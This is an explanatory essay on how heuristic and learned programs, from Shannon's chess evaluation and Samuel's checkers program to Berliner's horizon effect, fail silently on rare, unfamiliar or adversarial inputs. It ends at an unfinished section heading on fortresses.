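# When heuristic and machine-learning programs fail on unusual inputs

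## What a heuristic program is, and what it means for one to fail silently

A heuristic program solves problems with methods that usually work but are not guaranteed to. Such programs play chess, plan delivery routes and scan files for viruses. Machine-learning programs, which derive their rules from examples rather than from a programmer, also lack this guarantee. Both kinds can do well on thousands of ordinary inputs and then fail on an unusual one, often with nothing in the output to show the mistake.

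Marvin Minsky gave an early definition, still a good one, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his 1961 survey of the field. To count as successful, he wrote, a heuristic program must work well on a variety of problems, but it "may often be excused if it fails on some". He added that programmers often find it worthwhile to use a method that causes occasional failures if it improves performance overall. When Minsky wrote, a failure meant a lost game or an unproved theorem, so it was easy to excuse.

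Minsky also warned against treating "heuristic" as the opposite of "foolproof". A method that often fails is not a heuristic unless it improves problem-solving, and a method that never fails can still save a great deal of work. In his survey, he counted both a fallible program and a foolproof one as heuristic, because both were designed to reduce search. The Logic Theory machine of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon looked for proofs in elementary logic by working backwards from the theorem, and for some theorems it could search forever without finding the proof. Hao Wang's program for the same kind of logic would eventually prove anything provable, and it used far less machine time on the problems in question. Most heuristics, though, improve problem-solving on most cases without a guarantee for every case, and this is the sense of the word that matters for a study of failures.

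### Why programs need heuristics

If a program has a systematic way to check whether a proposed solution is acceptable, it can in principle try every possibility until one passes, but this can take too long. In a 1959 paper on a checkers program that learned from play, Arthur Samuel of IBM estimated that exploring the game completely would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three billion choices a second.

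The problem is far worse in chess. Claude Shannon observed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game has forty such pairs, which give 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, but this is an understatement, because the correct figure is about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Minsky remarked that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would not finish the calculation in any reasonable time, so faster hardware would not remove the need for shortcuts.

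Some games have an exact test for which player can win from any position. Shannon described one for Nim, in which players take matches from piles. You write the number of matches in each pile in binary, one under the other, and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches become 01, 10 and 11, which have two ones in each column, so the player about to move loses. A machine that applies this test plays perfectly. Nobody has such a test for chess, and Shannon thought there probably never would be one.

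### How a game program chooses a move

What a chess program has instead is an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without working out all its consequences. Shannon's illustrative version counts certain features of the position for each side, takes the differences and adds them up with weights:

f = w₁(n₁ − n₁′) + w₂(n₂ − n₂′) + w₃(n₃ − n₃′) + …

Each n is White's count of some feature, n′ is Black's count of the same feature, and w is the feature's weight. A king has a weight of 200, a queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) has a weight of −0.5, and each available legal move has a weight of 0.1. If White is a rook ahead but has one more isolated pawn and ten fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.5 in White's favour. Shannon acknowledged that the principles behind these numbers are generalisations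 from many past games, that they have only "a kind of statistical validity", and that a counterexample probably exists for every one of them.

The program combines this formula with looking ahead. It generates its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on down to some limit, then scores the positions it has reached. Programmers count this limit in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. When choosing a move, the program has to assume that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. It can't simply head for the position with the highest score because, as Samuel pointed out, getting there would require the opponent's cooperation.

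Shannon drew a small tree to show the procedure, with three moves for White and three replies by Black to each. The worst outcomes of White's moves are +1, −7 and −6. The individual scores below are made up to fit those values.

| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Worst for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | 0 | −7 |
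| C | +4 | +5 | −6 | −6 |

The highest score, +9, follows move B, but Black would answer B with the reply worth −7. The program uses a method called minimax. It takes the minimum of each row, since Black chooses the reply, and then the maximum of those minimums, since White chooses the move. It therefore plays A. In a deeper tree, the program alternates these two steps to carry the scores back from the last positions to the present one.

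The arithmetic of minimax is exact, so any error comes from the scores at the end of the tree, and one bad score can be enough to make the program choose the wrong move. Suppose White is forced to lose its queen from the position marked +1, so the position's true value is −8. The best move is then C, but the program still plays A and records its value as +1, because the calculation depends only on the scores.

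Shannon saw that this could happen regularly, because his formula makes sense only in quiet positions. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is nine points ahead for one ply, and a program that scores the position then gets a wildly wrong number. He therefore proposed following captures and other forcing moves until the position settles. Searching deeper also helps, and it can make up for a crude formula. Minsky judged that even a program that only counted pieces would play a devastating game if it could search every continuation to 20 levels, but about six was the practical limit for the largest computers of his day.

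### Programs that learn from examples

Shannon called his weights of 0.5 and 0.1 a rough estimate. In a machine-learning program, the programmer doesn't estimate the weights by hand but supplies the general form of the function and a procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Samuel's checkers program adjusted a small number of weights for features that a player would recognise. A modern neural network may have billions of weights, most with no meaning that a person could name.

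In the standard mathematical description, each example pairs an input X, such as a photograph, with the right output Y, such as the name of what it shows. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) describes the training data as samples from a joint distribution P(X,Y), from which the program learns to approximate P(Y|X), the probability of each output given the input. The training distribution is the range of inputs the examples came from, along with how often each input occurs. Developers ordinarily assume that the inputs a program receives in use will follow that same distribution. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022), a paper on robots that work in changing surroundings, notes that these inputs often do not, and that learned programs may then perform badly.

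The learned program gets its numbers from a different source than Shannon's does, but in both programs the numbers summarise past cases. A good fit to those cases guarantees nothing about inputs outside their range. Within the range, any guarantee covers only average performance, not the result on a particular input.

Minsky wrote that simple learning systems, by themselves, are useful only in recurrent situations and "cannot cope with any significant novelty". He meant devices that in effect average past experience, and he thought that methods for recognising patterns could make learning broadly useful by linking new cases to old ones. Present-day networks do a great deal of this linking, so his remark does not apply to them without qualification. But he also said that no method of generalising from experience works well in all possible universes, and that still applies. A program generalises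 successfully because the new cases resemble the old ones in the respects that its weights pick out, and some inputs will not resemble them in those respects.

### Silent failure

A program fails silently when it produces a wrong output that looks like a right one and comes with no error message, low confidence score or other warning. For example, a chess program with thirty seconds for each move may play a legal move, on time and in the usual format, that lets its opponent force a win. A bystander would see at once that the program had not dealt with the position if it crashed, ran out of time without moving, or declined to answer and handed the position to a person. Engineers call this last response abstention, and the program's designer has to provide for it.

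Whether a failure is silent depends a good deal on whether anyone can easily check the answer. In Minsky's outline, the Logic Theory machine stopped and reported failure when it ran out of subproblems to try, and a reader could verify any proof it found line by line. Except near the end of a game, proving that a chess move is sound would require a search that no machine can complete. Samuel's checkers program rejected illegal moves by its opponent, announced a win when the look-ahead reached one, and conceded when it was losing, but none of these signals would reveal that its scoring formula had misjudged a position.

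Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, described the same gap in machine learning. Learned programs tend to fail silently on unexpected inputs, without the warning one might hope for from well-designed software. They do so because they depend strongly on assumptions about their inputs, usually that each input is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. A typical image classifier does not test this assumption. Given a picture of something it has no label for, it scores each label it does have and returns the one with the highest score.

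Recent work on agents, programs in which a language model calls other software in a series of steps, uses "silent failure" in two senses. *RITE* (2026), an evaluation of shopping agents whose tools return faulty data, follows earlier work by Sun and colleagues in calling a failure silent when the output is well formed but wrong and the software raises no exception, the standard signal by which one piece of code reports an error to another. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system in daily use, uses a broader definition that includes any case in which an error signal existed somewhere but never reached a person in a form they could act on. The study found at least 28 such cases across 22 incidents, and new ones kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as defences accumulated. A single system is weak evidence for a general rate, and the study itself places little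 weight on the exact count.

The two senses of silent failure call for different repairs. If a warning existed but was not passed on, better reporting will fix the problem. If a program scores a lost position at +1, it has produced no warning, and somebody has to build a way of producing one. The narrower sense fits heuristic programs best.

### Rare inputs, unfamiliar inputs and adversaries

An unusual input may be rare or unfamiliar. Suppose that engineers train a program to steer an aircraft along runways by camera, using 100,000 images, of which 50 show fog and none show snow. Fog is a rare input. The program can learn a little from the 50 images, but if it got them all wrong, its average accuracy would drop by only 0.05 of a percentage point, which is one reason a good average can conceal a serious weakness. A snow-covered runway is an unfamiliar input, because the training data did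 not cover inputs of that kind. Engineers who know about the fog can collect more pictures of it, but often nobody has thought of the unfamiliar inputs.

The boundary is useful but not perfectly sharp, since someone could group fog and snow together as "poor visibility" and call both rare. It also applies to handwritten rules. Shannon listed an exposed king as a weakness, but only until the end game, when different principles apply. A program that kept using the rule in the end game would produce a wrong score just as quickly as before.

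An anomaly is a single strange input, such as one picture of snow. In a distribution shift, conditions change for longer, such as over a snowy winter, and the inputs as a whole no longer follow the training distribution. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* points out that detecting a shift arguably requires several samples, whereas detecting an anomaly means judging one. A monitor designed to detect shifts may therefore give no warning to the first aircraft that lands in snow.

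Finally, an adversary is a person or program that deliberately looks for inputs on which another program fails. These inputs may also be rare or unfamiliar, but because someone chose them, their frequency in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often they will occur. Minsky's survey gives a small example, a machine Shannon designed for a variant of the board game Hex in which one player tries to complete a path between two edges and the other tries to cut it. The machine represented the board as a network of resistors, applied a voltage across it and played wherever the current was largest. It played extremely well. Minsky knew that the method could produce unsound moves, but wrote that no one seemed to have been able to force one during a game. In a note added later, he reported finding a strategy that defeats the machine on large boards.

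Shannon had foreseen the danger for chess. A program that always makes the same move in the same position will lose again to anyone who repeats the moves that beat it. An opponent who has recorded a weakness that others find by chance once in a thousand games can therefore use it to win every time. Shannon proposed that the program choose at random among moves with nearly equal scores. This prevents exact repetition, but the program will still make a weak move wherever its evaluation function rates that move clearly above the alternatives.

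## Samuel's checkers program, 1959 to about 1980

Arthur Samuel chose checkers for studying machine learning because its rules are simpler than those of chess, which let him concentrate on the learning. He had a program playing on an IBM 701 computer in 1952, and by 1955 he had a version that learned. He worked on the program on and off for more than two decades, and in his reports he was unusually frank about what it did badly.

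The 1959 program chose its moves by minimax, much as Shannon had proposed for chess. It looked at least three plies ahead in an ordinary position and searched further if a jump was due. A jump is a capture, and checkers players must capture when they can. The program always stopped at 20 plies because it had run out of memory for storing moves.

### Learning from its own games

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In the simpler one, rote learning, the program saved positions it had met in play, each with the score its search had produced. Suppose it searches three plies from a position and saves the score. If that position later turns up at the end of another three-ply search, the program uses the saved score instead of its formula, so it in effect looks six plies ahead. It then saves the new score, which can extend a third search in the same way.

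By 1959 the record held about 53,000 positions. The program had learned to play a very good opening and to recognise most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. A stored position helps only when exactly that position comes up again, which is much less likely in the middle game than in the opening. Samuel estimated that the program would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better.

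Samuel's second method, which he called generalization, adjusted the weights in the scoring formula. He supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing the least useful with others from the list. It compared the formula's score for a position with the score from a search one turn later. If the later score was higher, the formula had presumably undervalued the earlier position, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it.

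This procedure checks the formula mainly against itself, so a useless formula could pass. For example, a formula that counted the squares on the board would pass perfectly because that number never changes. Samuel avoided this by always including one more feature, the difference in pieces between the two sides, whose weight the program could not change.

For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha proved better. In the first trials, bad play by the opponent often misled the program. When an opponent's mistake improved its position, the program attributed the improvement to its own features. Samuel therefore had it change its weights less when a position turned out better than predicted than when one turned out worse.

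After 28 games in a second series of trials, the program played a good middle game and usually won once it was a piece ahead. But its openings were weak, and it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner (a corner of the board with two playable squares).

### Learning from masters

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) described a faster way for the program to learn, using published games between masters. He had about 250,000 positions from these games on magnetic tape. At each position the program compared the published move with the other legal moves. It could get through 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual play.

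For each feature, the program counted the alternatives on which the feature had a lower value than on the book move (L) and those on which it had a higher value (H). The feature's weight was then

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

A feature that was always higher on the book move would get a weight of +1, and one with no connection to the masters' choices would get 0. For example, if control of the back row was lower on 81 alternatives than on the book move and higher on 19, its weight would be (81 − 19)/100 = 0.62.

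Samuel divided the game into six phases by the number of pieces left, with separate weights for each. In the fourth phase, the weights were 0.62 for back-row control, 0.56 for a king in the centre and −0.30 for advanced men. The program had therefore learned that pushing men forward was, on average, a bad sign. The table uses these three weights to score two invented positions. Each count is the program's total minus its opponent's, and the scores leave out the difference in pieces.

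| Feature | Weight | Count in position A | Count in position B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the back row | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |
| Kings in the centre | 0.56 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced men | −0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.58** | **0.82** |

Position A scores 0.62 + 0.56 − 0.60 = 0.58, and position B scores 0 + 1.12 − 0.30 = 0.82. The program chooses B, where it has given up its back row but has a second king in the centre. This may well be right in most positions, but it may be wrong if the opponent has a man about to reach the open back row and become a king. An open back row lowers the score by the same 0.62 in every position of that phase, so only the search can correct the error.

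Samuel's 1967 paper addressed this problem with the signature table, an idea he credited to Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. The program looked up combinations of features instead of adding the features up. In an early version, each table covered five related features, and each feature could favour the program (+), favour its opponent (−) or be even (0). The table had a separate entry for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations, such as + − 0 − −. An open back row could therefore lower the score a lot in one combination and almost not at all in another. The last version used 24 features in six tables, whose outputs went into two more tables and then into a final one.

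To compare the two methods, Samuel applied the formula for C to whole scores, counting how many alternatives the program rated below the book move and how many it rated at least as high. After about 175,000 book moves, the signature tables had reached 0.48, while the weighted sum had levelled off at 0.26. On a test set of 895 positions, the program with signature tables rated the book move above every alternative in 38 per cent of cases and rated exactly one alternative at least as high in another 26 per cent. Since two moves are often equally good, Samuel took the total of 64 per cent as a reasonable estimate of how often the program would find an acceptable move without searching.

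Even after 100,000 book positions, some combinations had never occurred, so their table entries were empty. Samuel was somewhat reassured because he thought combinations missing from the book games were also unlikely to arise in play. But the program also had to score every position at the end of its search. Because the search had to examine bad moves in order to reject them, many of these positions were ones that two masters would never reach. With unfilled tables, the program played somewhat erratically until it had done a good deal of learning.

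Samuel filled the gaps in his tables with estimates from neighbouring entries. One method assumed that a feature's effect could be added to the rest, although he had introduced the tables to avoid that assumption. He called this "a very dangerous form of extrapolation" but said that it was often the only recourse. Filling an empty entry removed a sign that the program had met an unfamiliar position. An estimated score looks just like one based on hundreds of master moves, so a wrong estimate would cause a silent failure.

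### Safe and risky ways to search less

Much of the program's strength came from searching deeply, which required leaving most possible moves unexamined. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves without any risk of missing a better one. In the small chess tree used earlier to explain minimax, move A guarantees White at least +1. Suppose a program next examines move B and finds that Black's second reply is worth −7. It can skip the third reply, because Black can already hold White to −7 after B, so B can't be better than A whatever the third reply is worth.

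Samuel wrote that alpha-beta pruning never changes which moves the program chooses. With eight moves available at each turn, searching ten plies without pruning would mean scoring about a billion positions, which would have taken over 1,000 hours. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning reduces this to about 66,000 positions and five minutes. The reduction was smaller in real games because the program could only guess which moves were best.

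Forward pruning saves more work by discarding moves that merely look bad. The program first ran a short search, which Samuel called a plausibility analysis, and ranked the moves by their scores. Near the limit of the main search, it kept only the best two or three. It also abandoned a line of play if the preliminary score fell too far short of what one side could get elsewhere. Samuel acknowledged that this was always risky because a deeper search might give a quite different score, and he remarked that there would otherwise be no reason to look ahead.

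Samuel found the clearest trouble with what he called pitch moves, in which a player gives up a piece for a better position and wins a piece back later. He wrote P for a pitch, J for a jump and N for a move that is neither a jump nor forcing. The table follows the sequence P, J, N, P, J, assuming that each jump takes one piece.

| Ply | Player | Move | Program's balance in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
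| 1 | Program | Pitch: offers a piece | 0 |
| 2 | Opponent | Jump: takes it | −1 |
| 3 | Program | Non-jump: improves its position | −1 |
| 4 | Opponent | Pitch: offers a piece in turn | −1 |
| 5 | Program | Jump: takes it | 0 |

The plausibility analysis normally stopped after two plies unless another jump was due. In the simpler sequence P, J, J, the program's jump is due after the second ply, so the analysis continues and includes the program winning its piece back. In P, J, N, P, J, no jump is due after the second ply, so the analysis stops with the program a piece down, and forward pruning may then discard the opening sacrifice as a blunder.

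A third ply doesn't help, because after the program's quiet third move there is still no jump due and the balance is still −1. It does help with another common sequence, P, J, P, J, J, in which the program makes a second sacrifice on the third ply and sets up a jump that keeps the analysis going. Samuel settled on a normal depth of two plies, or three when either of the first two moves was a jump, a compromise he called unsatisfactory. He also tried having the program keep a separate list of its best-looking sacrifices, but most of them gave a piece away for nothing, and the extra work took too much time. Chess programmers in the 1970s encountered the same problem, known as the horizon effect, in which a program misses consequences just beyond the limit of its search.

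Samuel thought that both of the longer sequences occurred "quite frequently in normal play", but he had no count. He wrote that any given kind of forward pruning worked very well in some situations and was quite inadequate in others, and that only very extensive tests would show how often each arose. In practice, he looked at the search trees and relied on the opinions of checkers masters. They told him that the trees were much denser than they needed to be, but whenever he pruned harder, the program occasionally played a conspicuously poor move, and he did not know how often this happened.

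### The Nealey game

In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who were editing a book on artificial intelligence, asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on the program's best game. So Samuel arranged for the program to play Robert Nealey, a blind checkers champion from Stamford, Connecticut. The program beat him in 1962. An IBM publication described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players.

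Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led development of the much stronger program Chinook, reexamined the game in his 1997 book *One Jump Ahead*, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints his analysis. Nealey had not yet won the state championship in 1962, but he won it in 1966. In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) add that Nealey never rose above the class below master.

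The game was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and let the program get a king without giving up anything in return. Samuel called this a losing move in his notes. Schaeffer thought that an understatement, because guarding the back row is one of the most important principles of checkers. Chinook needed to search only 11 plies to find a forced win for Samuel's program. Nealey had only one move that would have kept the draw.

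At move 25 the program weakened its back row. Samuel annotated the move as "Le coup de maître", a masterstroke, and declared the win certain. According to Schaeffer, it was a terrible blunder that nobody had previously pointed out in print. Nealey could have replied with an odd-looking move to the edge of the board, got a king within two moves, and drawn. He missed this move, soon conceded, and later wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep".

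Nealey's and Samuel's annotations make the same mistake. The move was legal and won the game, so neither man had an obvious reason to look at it again. A stronger program exposed the mistake more than thirty years later. Control of the back row had been on Samuel's list of features since 1959, so he had not overlooked it. Either Samuel's program gave it too little weight in that position or its search stopped before it reached the draw, but the record of the game doesn't show which.

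The win gave many people the impression that computers had mastered checkers. In 1992, after a Canadian research council had turned down his request for money to study the game, Schaeffer asked a council member why, and the reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Schaeffer and Lake report that Samuel apologised in letters for the trouble this misconception had caused and admitted that he had no idea how to make his program good enough to compete with the world champion.

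The year after his defeat, Nealey played the program again in six games by post, winning one and drawing five. Schaeffer and Lake call this a decisive victory, which seems strong for a match with five draws, although the program did not win a game. Samuel used a six-game series against Nealey, with the same result, to test his weighted sum, which then had 15 features. A checkers analyst, L. W. Taylor, picked out the program's six poorest moves, and Samuel had the program choose again in each position. It did no better with 20 features, but with only 10 it did distinctly better in two cases, perhaps because several weak features had together outweighed a good one.

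Samuel pointed out that the smaller formula might have made other and worse errors in positions he had not tested. Fixing the failures that turned up in six games gave little evidence about failures in other positions, so it did not show that ten features were enough.

### Stronger opponents and an old mistake

Accounts of the program's games against the world's best players differ. Samuel wrote in 1967 that Walter Hellman, the world champion, had beaten the program in all four games of a 1965 match played by mail, and that the program had drawn one hurried game with him in person. Schaeffer writes, in the University of Alberta excerpt, that Samuel took the program to the 1966 world championship match between Hellman and Derek Oldbury, which IBM sponsored on the condition that both men play the program. It lost all four games against each of them.

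Schaeffer and Lake report the same eight losses but date them to 1965. The four losses to Hellman may be the ones Samuel reported, but his paper does not mention Oldbury, and neither of Schaeffer's accounts mentions a draw. In all three accounts, the program did not win a game against Hellman.

In May 1977, a 1970 version of Samuel's program played two simultaneous games against a new program by Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott of Duke University. Samuel (1977) reported in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* that the Duke program seemed to be winning both games when time ran out, though later analysis suggested that one might still be a draw. The match was a poor measure of his program's strength because he had cut its time from five minutes a move to about 22 seconds.

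The other game showed a weakness that more time would not have fixed. Samuel's program kept a catalogue of positions from published games and played the recommended move whenever it met one. If someone had entered a wrong move, the program would repeat it every time that position came up, and Samuel thought this had happened in the match. The learned weights were less vulnerable to such errors because a few wrong examples made little difference among so many correct ones. But averaging over many examples can also keep a program from learning from a single good example of how to handle a rare position.

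### "Very badly indeed"

Samuel returned to the program's failures in an unpublished draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), which he called an epilogue to his two papers. In 1967 he had believed that signature tables had cured the main defects of the weighted sum and would prove vastly superior with more learning. In the draft he wrote that these hopes "were never realized". The program had made a promising start, but even players below master strength discovered basic limitations in it and led it into kinds of play where it did "very badly indeed".

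Samuel names no player, game or position in the draft, so we can't check how badly the program played or how many people did this. The draft is still good evidence, because Samuel had every reason to think well of his program. The players he describes were adversaries in the sense used here, because they steered the game towards a weakness once they had found it. They could do this without being better than the program at checkers in general. Researchers later used the same approach against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human.

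One likely explanation is that Samuel had both trained and tested the signature tables on moves from master games. A weaker player makes moves that masters avoid, and the game soon reaches positions that master games rarely contain. The score of 0.48 would not reflect poor play in those positions. Samuel does not make this argument in his draft, although his remarks on the empty table entries come close to it.

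The causes Samuel did name concern the information the program learned from. It had the rules, a list of features he had drawn up after consulting experts, and records of good players' moves. It lacked the experts' reasons for choosing those moves and their view of how much each feature mattered. It had to infer the weights by crediting or blaming all the features of a position more or less indiscriminately, and Samuel hoped the errors would cancel out over many examples. In his draft, he called the resulting improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than evidence that the procedure had any essential merit.

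A program that learns this way can choose the same move as a master for the wrong reason. If masters usually guard their back row in positions where they also hold the centre, a record of their moves may not show which of the two mattered. The program will play well as long as the two occur together, but it may have learned the wrong one, which an opponent could expose by creating a position with only one of them.

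Samuel thought the remedy was to get the reasons from the experts, but he knew this would be hard. In a longer version of the draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he wrote that checkers masters were often unable to explain their own moves, especially after years of study under other masters. Asking them to justify a move had always failed, because usually no move was best and several were less bad than the rest.

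He proposed instead asking masters why the rejected moves were bad. The answer would often be obvious, and each position would yield more information because most positions offer more bad moves than good ones. Masters were also less likely to have a memorable but false stock answer to a question they were seldom asked. The draft describes no trial of the idea.

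## Chess programs of the 1970s: losses beyond the search limit

Chess programs of the early 1970s stopped searching after about five plies, long before the end of the game. Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, studied how this limit affected their play during his doctorate at Carnegie-Mellon University. He named the horizon effect and analysed it in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and, at greater length, in his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974).

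Richard Greenblatt's program played in human tournaments in the late 1960s and reached class C, just below the middle of the scale for tournament players. No program had held a higher rating since, and Berliner blamed this on the design that all the leading programs shared. He wrote that anything the evaluation function can't detect where the search stops "does not exist as far as the program is concerned".

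Programmers already had a way to handle unfinished exchanges of pieces, called quiescence search, which used much the same idea as Shannon's 1950 proposal. When the normal search reaches its limit, the program keeps searching but examines only captures. At each step the side to move can make a capture or keep the present score, so neither side has to make a losing capture. The search stops when no capture improves the score. Stockfish, the leading chess program today, still searches captures this way while pieces are under attack, according to a forum post by syzygy (2025) in *Stockfish TI is coming*.

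### The trapped bishop

A quiescence search of this kind misses threats that are not captures. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives Berliner's classic example, a chess position, in modern notation. Each square has a letter for its column (a to h from White's left) and a number for its row (1 to 8 from White's side).

White has a bishop on a4, a pawn on e4 and a rook on the d column. Black has pawns on b5, c5 and d6, a bishop on d7 and a knight on f6. The pawn on b5 is attacking White's bishop. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then pushes the pawn from c5 to c4 and traps the bishop. White will lose the bishop and can at best get a pawn for it.

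Suppose the program searches three plies and then runs a quiescence search. The table shows White's net gain or loss of material, using Shannon's values (pawn 1, bishop or knight 3, rook 5). B, R and N stand for bishop, rook and knight, and x marks a capture. White and Black alternate, and White moves first in the second column.

| White's choice | Plies searched | Score the program finds | What Black does next | Actual result |
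|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat the bishop | Bb3, c4, Bxc4 | −2 (it sees bxc4) | Takes the bishop | −2 |
| Push the pawn first | e5, dxe5, Bb3 | −1 | Plays c4 and wins the bishop for a pawn | −3 |
| On the next turn, give up the rook too | Rxd7, Nxd7, Bb3 | −3 | Plays c4 and wins the bishop for a pawn | −5 |

The pawn's advance to e5 attacks Black's knight, so if Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight. Black therefore takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats on the third ply, where the normal search ends. Black's move to c4 would be the fourth ply. The quiescence search doesn't consider it because it is not a capture, and finds no capture that wins the bishop. The program scores the line at −1, although it is worth −3, and so chooses it over the line correctly scored at −2.

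One turn later the threat is back within three plies, and the program can delay it again by giving up the rook for Black's bishop. If the program values a bishop at exactly three pawns, this scores −3, the same as retreating, but if it values a bishop slightly higher, it will give up the rook. Berliner had seen programs keep delaying like this for five or six moves in a row, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

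The program's output doesn't reveal the failure, because the program scores the blunder higher than the sound move. Minimax also tends to select such errors, because a misjudged position can easily have the highest score the program can force.

### Avoiding a loss and grabbing a gain

Berliner called this the negative horizon effect. The program delays an unavoidable loss until it falls beyond the search limit, then evaluates the position as if the loss were gone. He also described a positive horizon effect, which other researchers had largely overlooked. In this case, the program either chooses moves that make an unattainable gain seem achieved, or takes a real gain too early and gets less than it could have.

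In one of his examples, the evaluation function gives credit for a white knight on e5, but Black can drive the knight away with a pawn as soon as it arrives. A program searching five plies chooses a line that exchanges a pawn on the first two plies and a rook on the next two, then moves the knight to e5 on the fifth. The exchanges delay Black's pawn move to the sixth ply, beyond the search limit, so the program scores the knight as well placed. It makes the pawn exchange to get this credit, and can't take the exchange back when its search a move later shows no gain.

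Another example shows a program taking a real gain too soon. White has a pawn two steps from the far edge of the board, where it would become a queen. Pushing it at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, and a three-ply search scores this as winning a knight for a pawn. White then has only a bishop and a knight left to force checkmate with, which is difficult. Two preparatory bishop moves, which Black can't prevent, would have let the pawn become a queen safely. The program's score for the early push counts the pieces correctly, but according to Berliner, the program lacks the knowledge that a gain already available may be worth more later. He did not think a deeper search was always the right way to supply that knowledge.

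### Extensions, and the cost of depth

As a further safeguard, Greenblatt's program and one from Northwestern University extended each new best line by two plies to check that its advantage lasted. This corrects the error in the bishop example, because two plies after the bishop retreats to b3, Black's pawn has reached c4 and the program finds that the bishop is still lost.

The extension reveals a threat that Black can carry out in one move, but it can miss one that takes two or more. Berliner remarked that programmers seldom noticed this because their programs played at a level where two-move threats were rare and other weaknesses mattered more. He argued that searching deeper would not remove the problem, since it was fairly easy to construct an example of it for any given depth.

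People could also exploit the effect on purpose. In an article first published in 1983, Friedel described how to save a lost endgame against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer of the time. White could take a black knight in the corner at once, but Black's two remaining pawns would then win. Friedel moved his king away from the knight instead. The computer had a simple winning king move, but its search showed that White could then come back and take the knight. It gave up a pawn to delay this, and a few moves later gave up the other. White took both pawns and then the knight, leaving Black with nothing to win with. By Friedel's account, taking the knight immediately would have lost, because the computer would have played correctly once it had no knight to save.

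Berliner estimated that searching two plies deeper multiplied the search time by about 20. From his own experience, he thought a master had to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game. At that rate, a 14-ply search would take about 700,000 times as long as a 5-ply search.

He proposed instead a search with no fixed depth limit. The program would continue from a position until every feature in its evaluation function had settled, not just the count of pieces. If the function penalised a blocked bishop, the program would have to determine whether the bishop was likely to stay blocked. It would do much more work on each position and examine far fewer of them, about 5,000 in all by his estimate. His own program, CAPS-II, regularly followed lines to 10 plies and solved some tactical problems that its rivals could not. But it missed others that a shallow search of every move would have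 solved, and he admitted that it did not play a good complete game.

### Berliner's forecast

In 1973 Berliner concluded that the structure of the best programs could not be extended to play at master level. He also wrote in his thesis that programs whose computation grows exponentially with depth "will never attain the Master level of play".

The forecast was wrong. In 1978 the Northwestern program, by then called CHESS 4.7, drew one game and won another against David Levy, an International Master, though Levy won the match. A history of chess engines published by the open-source chess project Leela Chess Zero (2018) calls him the first International Master to concede a draw and a loss to a computer. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) reported that the best program had by then beaten a grandmaster. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, using an evaluation function designed by people, beat the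 world champion, Garry Kasparov. *PAWN* (2026) treats that match as the start of chess's digital period.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, also had programs tested on one of Berliner's positions. White wins by walking the king round a wall of pawns, and Berliner had used the position to argue that a program needs a global plan. Berliner said that programs of 1974 would put the king in the centre of the board and then be unable to work out what to do next. McCarthy asked entrants at the 1989 world computer championship to try the position, and every program he reported on found the solution by search alone in three to twenty seconds. Transposition tables helped by storing positions already examined, so that a program did not have to search them again when it reached them by a different order of moves. Belle, the strongest machine of the early 1980s, had failed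 on this position with its table switched off.

Berliner had underestimated how much deeper faster machines and better search methods would allow programs to search. CHESS 4.7 examined about 3,000 positions a second, and Stockfish can now examine over 500 million on the best hardware, about 170,000 times as many. He was right that each increase in depth only moves the limit. But a mistake beyond the limit matters only if the opponent can exploit it, and by 1997 even the world champion could not do so often enough to win.

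Later programs adopted something like Berliner's advice to put more work into evaluating each position. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, used a neural network to evaluate positions, and Stockfish added a smaller one in 2020. These networks learn from games how to evaluate positions, whereas Berliner had expected to write the patterns by hand.

### Fortresses

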